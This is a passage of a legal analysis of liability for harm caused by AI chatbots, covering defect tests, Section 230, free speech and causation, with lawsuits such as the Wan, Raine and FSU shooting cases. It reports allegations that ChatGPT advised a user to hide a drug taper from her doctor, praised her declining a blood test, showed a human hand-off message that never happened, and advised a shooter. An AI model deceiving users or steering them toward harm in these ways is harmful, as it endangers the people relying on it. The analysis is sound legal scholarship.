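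The court's treatment of disclaimers may not last. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that as people come to rely on AI, it gets harder to argue that a reasonable user would not believe it. A Munich court has already rejected a similar argument from Google, whose AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google argued users could check the results, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction. Google said it would appeal.

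A stronger case than Walters's went ahead in July 2026, when Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. He also alleges, citing the chatbot itself as his source, that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge would not reject that theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. A chatbot's account of its own programming is weak evidence, because it can be fluent whether or not it is true.

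### The tests for a defect

The patient's injury is on the list, so she must next prove a defect. Under Article 7, that depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, not on what she expected.

Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists some of them. For the medication app, the most important are probably how the maker presented it, how people could foreseeably use it, and the specific needs of its intended users. An app for a clinic's patients has to be safe for people who are ill, worried and not medically trained. Courts must also consider safety regulations, recalls, the effect of other products used with the product, and its ability to learn after release. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider any failure to prevent it.

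A court can assess a general-purpose model even though it has no single intended use, because the directive's test covers *reasonably foreseeable* use. This includes lawful and readily predictable behaviour and even some misuse. A provider that knows people ask its model about medicines can't avoid this test by calling the model a writing assistant. Presentation still matters, because the public may expect less of a bare model that software developers rent than of the same model inside an app with a clinic's name on it.

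American courts use two main tests for a defective design, and states differ on which they prefer. Under the *consumer expectations test*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, the court weighs the design's danger against its benefits. The Restatement (Third) requires the claimant to show that a *reasonable alternative design*, meaning a practical change, would have reduced the risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. California's rule favors claimants more. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can use either test, and under the risk-utility test, once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

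The consumer expectations test suits AI badly in one respect, because if everybody knows that chatbots make things up, nobody expects them to be accurate. A manufacturer could then lower the standard by selling unreliable products for long enough. The EU wording partly guards against this, because people can be *entitled* to expect more than they have learned to put up with. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court also confined the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. A provider would say that ordinary people have no such experience of language models. The patient could answer that people don't need to understand language models to expect that a medicines app won't take an epileptic off her tablets in six days.

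Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a sensible taper one day and a six-day schedule the next. In the US, the patient would have trouble calling the six-day schedule a *manufacturing defect*, which means that a unit departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. Her copy of the model was identical to everyone else's, and the random choice was part of the design. She therefore can't easily use this claim to avoid having to show an alternative design. In the EU, she can't treat the answer itself as the defective product, because the directive does not count information as a product. In both systems she is better off arguing that the app produces such answers too readily, or that nothing in it stops them from reaching patients.

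### One dangerous answer in 100,000

How often must a model give dangerous answers before it counts as defective? If a model answers one medical question in 100,000 dangerously, and people ask it 10 million medical questions a week, about 100 people a week receive a dangerous answer, or 5,200 a year. The other 9,999,900 answers each week are harmless, and many are useful.

People have started to bring claims of this kind. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who says ChatGPT's dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

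The best precedent for people harmed by a model's wrong answers is *A v. National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the 1985 directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test to identify the infected bags. The High Court held that the blood was defective even though the authority could not have avoided the risk, because the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood and had not been told otherwise. On that reasoning, a low error rate is not a defence against claims by the people whom the errors harm.

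The provider would cite *Gee v. DePuy* (2018), in which the same court took a different approach to metal hip replacements. All such hips shed some debris, which injures some patients. The judge held that this tendency was not a defect in itself. The claimants had to show that the hip carried an abnormal risk compared with other hips available at the time, and they failed. A language model resembles the hip more than the blood, because every copy makes occasional errors, not just a few bad units. If every competing model also gives one dangerous answer in 100,000, the provider has a respectable argument that this risk is normal for such products.

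Where the errors fall matters a great deal. Suppose one medical question in 10,000 is about stopping an anti-seizure drug, which makes 1,000 such questions a week. If all 100 dangerous answers are replies to those questions, people with epilepsy who ask about this get a dangerous answer 10 percent of the time. A court that looks only at the average error rate would miss this, and Article 7's reference to the needs of the intended users gives it a reason to look further. Errors that cluster like this look like a defect on almost any test. The provider's case is much stronger if the errors are scattered across every kind of question with no known pattern.

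The provider could also raise the *development risk defence* in Article 11, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The defence fails if the error rate was already known. In the blood case, the court refused the defence because the risk was known, even though no one could tell which bags were infected. Member states may also exclude the defence.

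Proof that **a cheap fix existed** would help the patient most in the United States, where she may have to propose an alternative design. Suppose 100 people a week get a dangerous answer, one in ten of them follows it, and one in ten of those is seriously injured. That makes one serious injury a week, at a cost of €400,000. A second model that screens every answer for a tenth of a cent would cost €10,000 a week and, if it caught 90 percent of the dangerous answers, would prevent €360,000 of harm a week.

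But screening can also block good answers. If it blocks 1 percent of them, about 100,000 people a week go without one. If just one in 50,000 of those answers would have prevented an equally serious injury, the screen causes two injuries a week and prevents 0.9. Under the Restatement, courts should consider the overall safety of the alternative, so the patient should propose something narrower, such as a check on drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly that hands the user off to a pharmacist. Claimants already plead specific features like these. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT stayed engaged with suicidal users and displayed a message about a hand-off to a human that never took place.

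EU law does not require claimants to show an alternative design, although evidence of a cheap fix would surely help their case. A better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect.

**The app showed a warning.** A line at the bottom of the screen saying AI can make mistakes does little to protect the manufacturer from liability in the EU. The recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The Restatement also does not accept a warning as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. The warnings in *Walters* mattered more because the question there was whether a reader would believe the output. A specific warning beside the schedule, telling the patient not to stop her tablets without calling the clinic, would help both her and the defence far more. If she ignored it, a court could reduce her compensation for her own fault.

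**Human advisers err more often.** Suppose nurses on a telephone line would give a dangerous answer once in 20,000 questions, or 500 times a week at the same volume. Replacing them with the model would then spare 400 people a week from dangerous answers. That might be enough for a health ministry to permit the app. It matters less in a lawsuit, because a nurse who told an epilepsy patient to stop their medication in six days would probably be negligent, and her employer would have to pay. The provider is therefore asking for an exemption that the nurse does not have. But it can fairly complain that nobody pays for the nurse's blameless mistakes. If the provider must pay for every error the model makes, while the nurses' employer pays only for careless ones, a clinic may choose the nurses and more patients will be hurt.

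### Products that become defective later

A model can also become more dangerous after its release. Suppose that in March it gives one dangerous answer per million medical questions, or ten a week. In June the provider updates it to refuse fewer requests, and the rate rises to one in 100,000. The application maker has changed nothing, but its app now gives dangerous answers ten times as often.

A provider that still controlled the software cannot defend itself by showing that the model was safe in March. Under Article 11(2), the same applies if the defect was the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied one and didn't may be liable for the resulting harm. It is not liable on this ground if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

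Similarly, under the European Union's new directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. If learning or an update changes the product substantially, it counts as a new product from that moment under the recitals, which restarts the ten-year period after which claims expire. Such a change may also bring a model released before 9 December 2026 under the directive. But a company does not admit that the earlier version was defective merely by fixing a fault.

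Under American design-defect law, courts generally judge a product as it was when sold, and sellers have a separate, narrower duty to warn about dangers discovered later. That rule made sense for products such as ladders, but when a model runs on the provider's servers, a claimant can argue that the provider distributes the product again each time someone uses it.

### Free speech and Section 230

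American defendants have two further defences. The first, which *Garcia* left open, is that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) describes how Character.AI makes this argument by comparing claims against its chatbots to dismissed suits over music, films and video games. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is contesting OpenAI's use of the same defence in federal court.

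The precedent that should worry the patient most is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable, because product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book, and found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by comparing them to a compass. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A medicines app that calculates a schedule for one patient seems closer to the compass than to the encyclopedia.

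OpenAI has revived the argument that a chatbot is a service. Its court filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service" and not a product, according to the National Law Review. Even if a court agreed, negligence claims could survive.

Social media cases have given some support to claimants who, like Garcia, challenge a product's design features rather than its words. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* recounts that one jury awarded $6 million in March 2026, half of it in punitive damages. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a ruling against Meta in which the court held that the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) had not addressed liability for design features. Meta expects to win on appeal. However, endless scrolling is easier to separate from content than a chatbot's answers are.

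The second defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum when a user posts a lie. It fits a language model poorly, because the model composes the answer and the statute does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating the content. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why the section does not protect AI-generated falsehoods. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many of the first chatbot cases rest on legal theories that do not depend on Section 230.

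The defence is still strong where another person wrote the harmful material. Goldman, in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, reports a ruling that barred even design defect claims because one man had created all the content at issue. The application maker could rely on that ruling if its app had copied the six-day schedule word for word from a leaflet that another company wrote. If the model composed the schedule itself, or garbled a sound leaflet, the application maker would find it much harder to blame someone else for the words.

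## Causation when several companies and people contributed

To be entitled to a remedy, the patient must prove the defect and connect it to her injury. The EU directive requires a causal link but does not define one, so national courts apply their own tests, within the limits of the principle of effectiveness. American states also have their own tests, which are mostly similar.

Her claim depends on three links. A defect at some stage of the supply chain must have led to the six-day schedule. The schedule must have led her to stop her tablets the way she did, and stopping them that way must have led to the seizure and the fall. The evidence for the first link is mostly technical, the evidence for the second is largely her own testimony, and a neurologist will have to testify about the third.

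A defendant needs to rebut only one link in the causal chain. The multiplication problem that Cohen described is also worse here, because courts treat causation as a single element. If the patient shows that each of the three links is 75 percent likely, and the links are independent, the probability that all three hold is only about 42 percent. Judges seldom make this calculation, but a defendant's expert may present it.

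### Factual and legal causation

Courts usually decide *factual causation* with the *but-for test*, under which the defendant's wrong caused the injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The test fails when two causes were each enough to produce the injury. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire that the railway had allegedly started merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, neither counts as a cause under the but-for test. Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted that the railway was liable if its fire was a *substantial factor* in the damage.

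The same thing can happen in the clinic's app. Suppose the application maker's instructions would have made any model write a six-day schedule, and the fine-tuned model would have written one without those instructions. Each company can truthfully say that its mistake made no difference. The Restatement (Third) treats both mistakes as causes. Legal theorists often use the *NESS test*, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré began and Richard Wright developed, and which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The instructions pass because they were sufficient together with an ordinary model and the patient's question, and an ordinary model and the question would not have been sufficient without them.

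*Legal causation*, which American lawyers often call proximate cause, limits how far liability extends. The injury must be of a foreseeable kind and must come from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. An adult who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on a friend's toe.

A later human decision can also break the chain of causation, and lawyers then call it an *intervening* or *superseding* act. It generally doesn't break the chain if the defendant should have guarded against that decision. For example, a locksmith who leaves a shop unlocked is still partly responsible if a burglar steals from it.

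### Without the model, or without the defect

To apply the but-for test, courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had not done wrong. They change only the wrong, so if a car had faulty brakes, they imagine the same car with working brakes. In this case they would imagine the same model without its defect. The parties will disagree about what to compare, and the patient's lawyer might ask what would have happened without the model at all. There would have been no schedule, so the provider would be a cause of the injury. But by that reasoning the provider is also a cause of every sentence the app has ever written, just as a steelworks is a cause of every collision involving a car made from its steel.

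Causation then depends on what the defect was. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous schedule for 0.5 percent of questions like the patient's, the fine-tuned model for 2 percent, and the finished app for 5 percent. (Measuring such rates is a separate problem.) If no competing model can do better than 0.5 percent, the provider can argue that its model had no defect, so there is nothing to remove. If the public is entitled to a model that never writes such schedules, the defect accounts for the 0.5 percent.

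The patient could better describe the defect as safeguards that fine-tuning removed too easily. A sturdier model might have stayed at 0.5 percent after fine-tuning, so this defect also accounts for the rise to 2 percent, and perhaps for part of what the app added later. She would have to show that the provider could have built such a model, or at least that people were entitled to expect one.

The same choice arises in discrimination cases. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, measure the effect of a trait A, such as a job applicant's political belief, on a decision Y:

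ACE = P(Y = y⁺ | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = y⁺ | do(A = 0))

ACE stands for average causal effect and y⁺ for a favourable decision. The word "do" means that somebody sets A to a value and lets everything else follow, instead of observing people who already have that value. In the clinic case, A could be the application maker's design and Y a dangerous schedule. The effect is then 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points, provided that the right comparison is an app that adds no danger to the fine-tuned model. The formula doesn't determine whether that comparison is right. A judge might decide that a medicines app ought to make the underlying model safer, in which case the second figure should be well below 2 percent and the application maker's effect is larger.

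That argument also applies to the clinic. If a careful clinic would have had a nurse check the schedules, and the check would have caught nine in ten dangerous ones, there is a 90 percent probability that the missing check was a but-for cause of the harm, even though the clinic did not increase the model's error rate.

### Dividing one answer among three companies

Suppose 1,000 patients ask the app the same question and 50 of them get a dangerous schedule. If they had asked the fine-tuned model directly, 20 would have got one, and if they had asked the original model, five would have. On the simplest reading, five of the 50 patients (10 percent) got a dangerous schedule because of the original model, 15 (30 percent) because of the fine-tuning and 30 (60 percent) because of the app. The injured patient is one of the 50, but nobody can tell which group she belongs to.

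If she has to show that a company's stage more likely than not made the difference, she succeeds only against the application maker. It pays the full €400,000, and the modifier and the provider pay nothing, although their stages account for 20 of the 50 schedules. American courts often apply the same test in drug and chemical cases by asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk. A federal appeals court required this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), where families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The app would meet this test because it raised the rate from 2 to 5 percent, a factor of 2.5.

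The patient does not really need to establish each company's share to claim against the application maker, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components in its product. She can compare the finished app with a safe one. The shares matter when the application maker is bankrupt and she has to claim from its suppliers, or when it pays her and then seeks some of the money from them.

The shares also depend on the order of the comparison. Someone could equally well start with the original model, add the app's instructions, and then add the fine-tuning. That requires a fourth rate, for the app running on the original model. If the instructions multiply the danger by 2.5 on any model, this rate is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 percent, and the shares are very different.

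| Order of comparison | Rate at each step | Provider | Modifier | Application maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then app | 0.5%, 2%, 5% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| App, then fine-tuning | 0.5%, 1.25%, 5% | 10% | 75% | 15% |

Neither order is the correct one. The stages interact, and some schedules needed both the fine-tuning and the instructions, so whichever stage is counted last gets credit for all of those. The but-for test in effect puts every defendant last, because a court takes the finished app and removes one company's mistake. Removing the instructions cuts the rate from 5 to 2 percent, a 60 percent reduction, and removing the fine-tuning cuts it from 5 to 1.25 percent, a 75 percent reduction. Both companies' shares are above 50 percent, so both are liable. The shares add up to 135 percent because one injury can have two necessary causes.

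If instead the instructions add a flat 3 points to any model, the app on the original model has a rate of 3.5 percent, and the modifier's share is 30 percent in either order. The modifier's liability therefore depends on the app's rate on the original model, which can't be calculated from the other three rates alone. A court that receives only those three should ask for that rate too.

A method from game theory, the *Shapley value*, averages each party's share over the possible orders. With the rates in the table, the modifier's share is 52.5 percent, the application maker's is 37.5 percent and the provider's is 10 percent. This is a defensible way to divide the damages, but a party's share isn't the probability that it caused the injury, so a court would be wrong to apply the 50 percent rule to it.

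The model's random choice of words makes it hard to test causation by asking what would have happened without the maker's instructions. The division assumes that 20 of the 50 patients would have got a dangerous schedule from the fine-tuned model anyway. But if every answer is a fresh draw, a patient who got a dangerous schedule from the app would have had a 98 percent chance of a safe one without the instructions. That seems to show that the instructions caused her seizure. By the same reasoning, though, the position of a comma in the instructions would also count as a cause, which nobody believes, because moving it would have produced a fresh draw with a 95 percent chance of a safe answer.

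A similar coincidence arose in *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), where a tree fell on a speeding tram. At a lawful speed the tram would have been somewhere else, but speeding did not make the tree more likely to fall, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court did not treat the speed as a cause of the accident. The patient likewise has to show that a defect raised the risk of a dangerous schedule. The added shares measure that increase in risk, which is a good reason to keep using them despite their faults.

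### When a supplier's share is below half

The more-likely-than-not rule creates poor incentives when the same pattern repeats across many patients. The application maker pays for all 50 dangerous schedules, while the provider and the modifier pay nothing, so liability gives them no reason to make their stages safer.

Under *proportional liability*, each company pays a share of the damages equal to the probability that it caused the harm. The patient would receive €240,000 from the application maker, €120,000 from the modifier and €40,000 from the provider. The House of Lords adopted something close to this in *Barker v. Corus* (2006), where several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Each employer had to pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within months, because victims would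 have lost the shares owed by employers that no longer existed. The patient would face the same problem if the application maker went bankrupt. Proportional liability helps her against the two suppliers but takes away her right to collect everything from one solvent company, so whether she is better off depends on which companies can pay.

*Market-share liability* comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, the daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. This does not fit the clinic case, where the companies are all known and made different things. It would fit better if the app sent each question to one of several providers'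 models and nobody had recorded which one answered. Even then, the models would have different error rates, while the DES makers all sold the same drug, so a fair share would have to reflect both how many questions each model answered and how often it made errors.

A claim for *loss of chance* treats the lost chance of avoiding harm, rather than the harm itself, as the damage. Suppose the clinic had promised that a nurse would review conversations about stopping medication but never arranged it, and the review would have caught 40 percent of dangerous schedules. Under the ordinary rule, the patient's claim against the clinic would fail because she would probably have been hurt anyway. Under loss of chance, she would recover 40 percent of her loss, or €160,000. French courts accept such claims, as do courts in many American states in medical cases. The House of Lords refused one in *Gregg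 v. Scott* (2005), where a doctor's mistake had reduced a patient's chance of surviving cancer from 42 to 25 percent. Most of these cases concern doctors and lawyers who had undertaken to protect a particular person's prospects, a description that fits a clinic fairly well but hardly fits a model provider.

### From the schedule to the seizure

The patient asked *how* to stop her tablets, which suggests that she wanted instructions and would have followed a slow schedule as readily as a fast one. This weakens the argument the defendants will make, that she already wanted to stop and would have done so anyway, perhaps with a schedule from another chatbot. Her decision to follow the schedule she was given doesn't break the chain of causation either, because people use a medicines app to act on its answers, and the danger of a bad schedule is that somebody will follow it.

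Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If a nurse at the clinic saw the schedule and did not object, the application maker still owes the patient the full amount, which only the patient's own fault can reduce.

The 41 percent relapse rate from the 1991 trial is less damaging to her case than it looks, because it covers two years and she had her seizure two days after the last tablet. Spread evenly, the rate is about 0.4 percent a week, and even if every relapse had come in the first six months, it would be only 1.6 percent a week. Her neurologist therefore has to show that rapid withdrawal raised the risk in that week above roughly 3.2 percent, double the higher figure. That is much easier than showing that she would otherwise have stayed free of seizures for good. The 41 percent will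 matter more when the court works out her future earnings, because she might have had a later seizure and lost some of them anyway.

### The death of Bowen Wan

In a real case with similar facts, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. Wan was 31 and had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for years. According to KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026), her parents allege that she followed a schedule, created with ChatGPT, that took her from her regular dose to nothing in about 25 days, and that no doctor had recommended it. OpenAI supplied both the model and the application, so the suit largely avoids the first problem, dividing responsibility for an answer among companies, and depends on the human and medical links in the causal chain.

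EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) sets out the parents' chronology. Amazon had told their daughter, Wan, that it was eliminating her job, and she thought her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. On 16 January she began reducing her dose from 400 milligrams a day, following a plan from GPT-4o, the model her ChatGPT used at the time. Before a doctor's appointment on 29 January, the chatbot allegedly advised her not to mention the taper. She declined a blood test that would have measured her lamotrigine level, and the chatbot allegedly praised the decision. She died on or about 12 February.

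The appointment may be the parents' best evidence on the second link. Thirteen days into the taper, Wan saw a doctor who could have intervened, and if the allegation is true, ChatGPT's advice helped keep that doctor uninformed. That would weaken any argument by OpenAI that Wan had her own reasons for stopping and would have stopped without ChatGPT. In the logs, she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it did not, and OpenAI will no doubt rely on the exceptions.

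Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. Whether or not that allegation succeeds as a separate claim, it bears on causation, because a court would not let a doctor who wrote a withdrawal plan argue that the patient's decision to follow it was an independent cause.

The medical link is harder to prove. The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as *sudden unexpected death in epilepsy*, or SUDEP, which also kills people who take their tablets. A 2017 guideline from two American medical societies estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, or roughly one in 13,500 over the 27 days of Wan's taper. Hers was probably higher, because The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026)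 describes her epilepsy as severe. An expert has to compare this background risk with the risk during the taper, because a low background risk alone does not prove that the taper killed her. The guideline helps the parents because it identifies frequent convulsive seizures as a major risk factor. They allege that she had seizures as the dose fell and that ChatGPT called her symptoms part of recovery.

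After her death, her lamotrigine level was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's reference range. This is good evidence that she had cut her dose, but much weaker evidence of why she died.

OpenAI's best argument may come from the drug's label. As EconoTimes points out, the label's minimum for a staged withdrawal is two weeks, and ChatGPT's plan took about 25 days. If the defect was the plan's speed, OpenAI can argue that a schedule at the label's minimum would have been faster. The parents can answer that doctors called this taper unsafe and likely to trigger seizures, and that ChatGPT later sped it up. They would have a stronger argument if they described the defect as ChatGPT's reassurance. A safe system would have told a woman whose seizures were returning to call her doctor that day, so her outcome would be compared with that of a patient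 who goes back on her drug or gets help.

California's causation rules suit the parents fairly well. Juries there decide whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the parents need not prove that the taper was the only cause. They allege only that it contributed to her death. But conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI has not publicly addressed causation. Its spokesman called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. No court has ruled on the claims.

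Medical causation may be easier to prove in a suit over a fatal overdose. The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, on the day he died (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)). Toxicology can identify a drug combination much more directly than an autopsy can explain a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). The family would still have to show that he took the mixture because of the advice.

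### The Florida State University shooting

When someone acts on a chatbot's answer and attacks another person, legal causation becomes the main dispute. On 17 April 2025, Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, killed two people there and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two people killed, sued both Ikner and OpenAI. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Ikner on guns and ammunition, and on where and when he would find the most potential victims (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

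Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) contains two causal theories that need different comparisons. The first is that ChatGPT's answers helped Ikner carry out the attack, so a court must ask what he would have done without them. He had already taken the guns from his stepmother, and much of what he asked about is in any owner's manual. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate the shotgun, but by its own account the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner went back for a pistol, so those instructions did not directly cause Chabba's death. The alleged advice about time and place matters more because it could explain why Chabba in particular was in danger.

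In the second theory, Joshi alleges that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning imminent harm, and that OpenAI should have built a system that alerted a person.

According to CyberScoop, Chabba's family relies on records showing that ChatGPT could recall its past conversations with Ikner, so the warning signs were available together. For those signs to have made a difference, a reviewer would have had to read the flagged chats, believe them and call the police, and the police would have had to find Ikner in time. Joshi alleges months of conversations, which makes timely intervention more plausible, but CyberScoop reports that she relies on "information and belief" for the claim that he consulted ChatGPT in his car that morning. An alert at that point would probably have come too late.

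OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about Ikner's plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Joshi must therefore argue that a product that discusses guns and crowded places with a disturbed user is dangerous because he might attack people.

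The duty to warn may be the harder obstacle. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. A Florida appeals court refused to impose a duty to warn on psychiatrists in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because violence is hard to predict. OpenAI can argue that it should have no such duty if a psychiatrist who meets the patient has none at common law. Joshi can answer that OpenAI had a written record of everything Ikner typed. She can also answer that her first theory doesn't require a duty to warn, because it concerns what ChatGPT told him.

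### Suicide after long conversations

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause unless the defendant had custody of the person, had a special duty of care, or had caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

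OpenAI says Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". In a filing quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company says that Raine had reported recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that the company also blames his misuse of ChatGPT.

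His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to the but-for test but don't decide it, because a vulnerable person can still die from something that would not have killed somebody else. The 100 referrals are evidence that ChatGPT tried to direct him towards help, but also that it had detected the danger and continued the conversation. It is hard to call a teenager's conversations about suicide unforeseeable misuse when the company has written terms that forbid them.

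California precedent helps OpenAI somewhat. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to a professional. But the plaintiffs there mainly claimed that the pastors had failed to prevent a suicide, whereas Raine's parents say that ChatGPT encouraged one. Words alone can be a legal cause of suicide. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction because she had told her boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck filling with carbon monoxide. The trial judge could point to that one instruction, but a conversation that runs for months may contain no single message without which the person would have lived.

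Asbestos law offers a way round this. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), California's Supreme Court accepted that nobody can identify the fibres that started a cancer. A worker can instead prove that exposure to the defendant's product was a substantial factor in adding to the risk. A family could similarly argue that hundreds of chatbot messages added to the risk of suicide. The comparison is imperfect because scientists had decades of data on asbestos and cancer, and no comparable data yet exist on chatbots and suicide.

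Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)), so they may have a better comparison. If his conversations changed markedly after the upgrade, his earlier chats show how the product behaved without the alleged defect, though other things in his life may have changed at the same time. The suit was one of seven that the Tech Justice Law Project and another group filed on 6 November 2025, some of them for people who survived delusions. A California court has since coordinated several of the cases. *Garcia* settled before a jury could consider causation.

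### Whether opaque models defeat the tests

Some lawyers think the legal tests themselves are a problem, in addition to the difficulty of establishing the facts. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that these tests were built for human conduct. People leave emails and memos, and lawyers can cross-examine them about their reasons. A neural network spreads its decision over thousands of artificial neurons and may rely on patterns that no person can perceive. Even its creators may be unable to foresee what it will do. If legal causation depends on foreseeability, Bathaee reasons, a claimant may be unable to prove it.

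He rejects transparency rules because they would burden startups and might demand something that engineers cannot deliver. He also rejects strict liability, which is supposed to make companies take precautions or insure, because he thinks they can't do this sensibly for effects they cannot foresee. He proposes a sliding scale instead. Where a person makes the decision with a model's help, the ordinary tests should mostly work. Where the model acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it.

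Courts often find causation without knowing the mechanism, which weakens his argument. They held that smoking caused lung cancer based on population studies, long before biologists could trace the steps in a particular lung. In *McGhee v. National Coal Board* (1972), the House of Lords held an employer liable for a worker's dermatitis after it failed to provide showers, although doctors could not say exactly how brick dust produced the disease. The 0.5, 2 and 5 percent rates are evidence of the same type, so an expert can use them to establish that the app's instructions make dangerous schedules more common without explaining the model's internal workings.

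Foreseeability is also less demanding than Bathaee suggests. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children play, and that was enough for liability. Similarly, a provider that can foresee dangerous dosing advice need not foresee how its model will arrive at a six-day schedule. Strict liability survives his objection for a similar reason, because a company can measure how often its model fails, and insure against those failures, without knowing why they happen.

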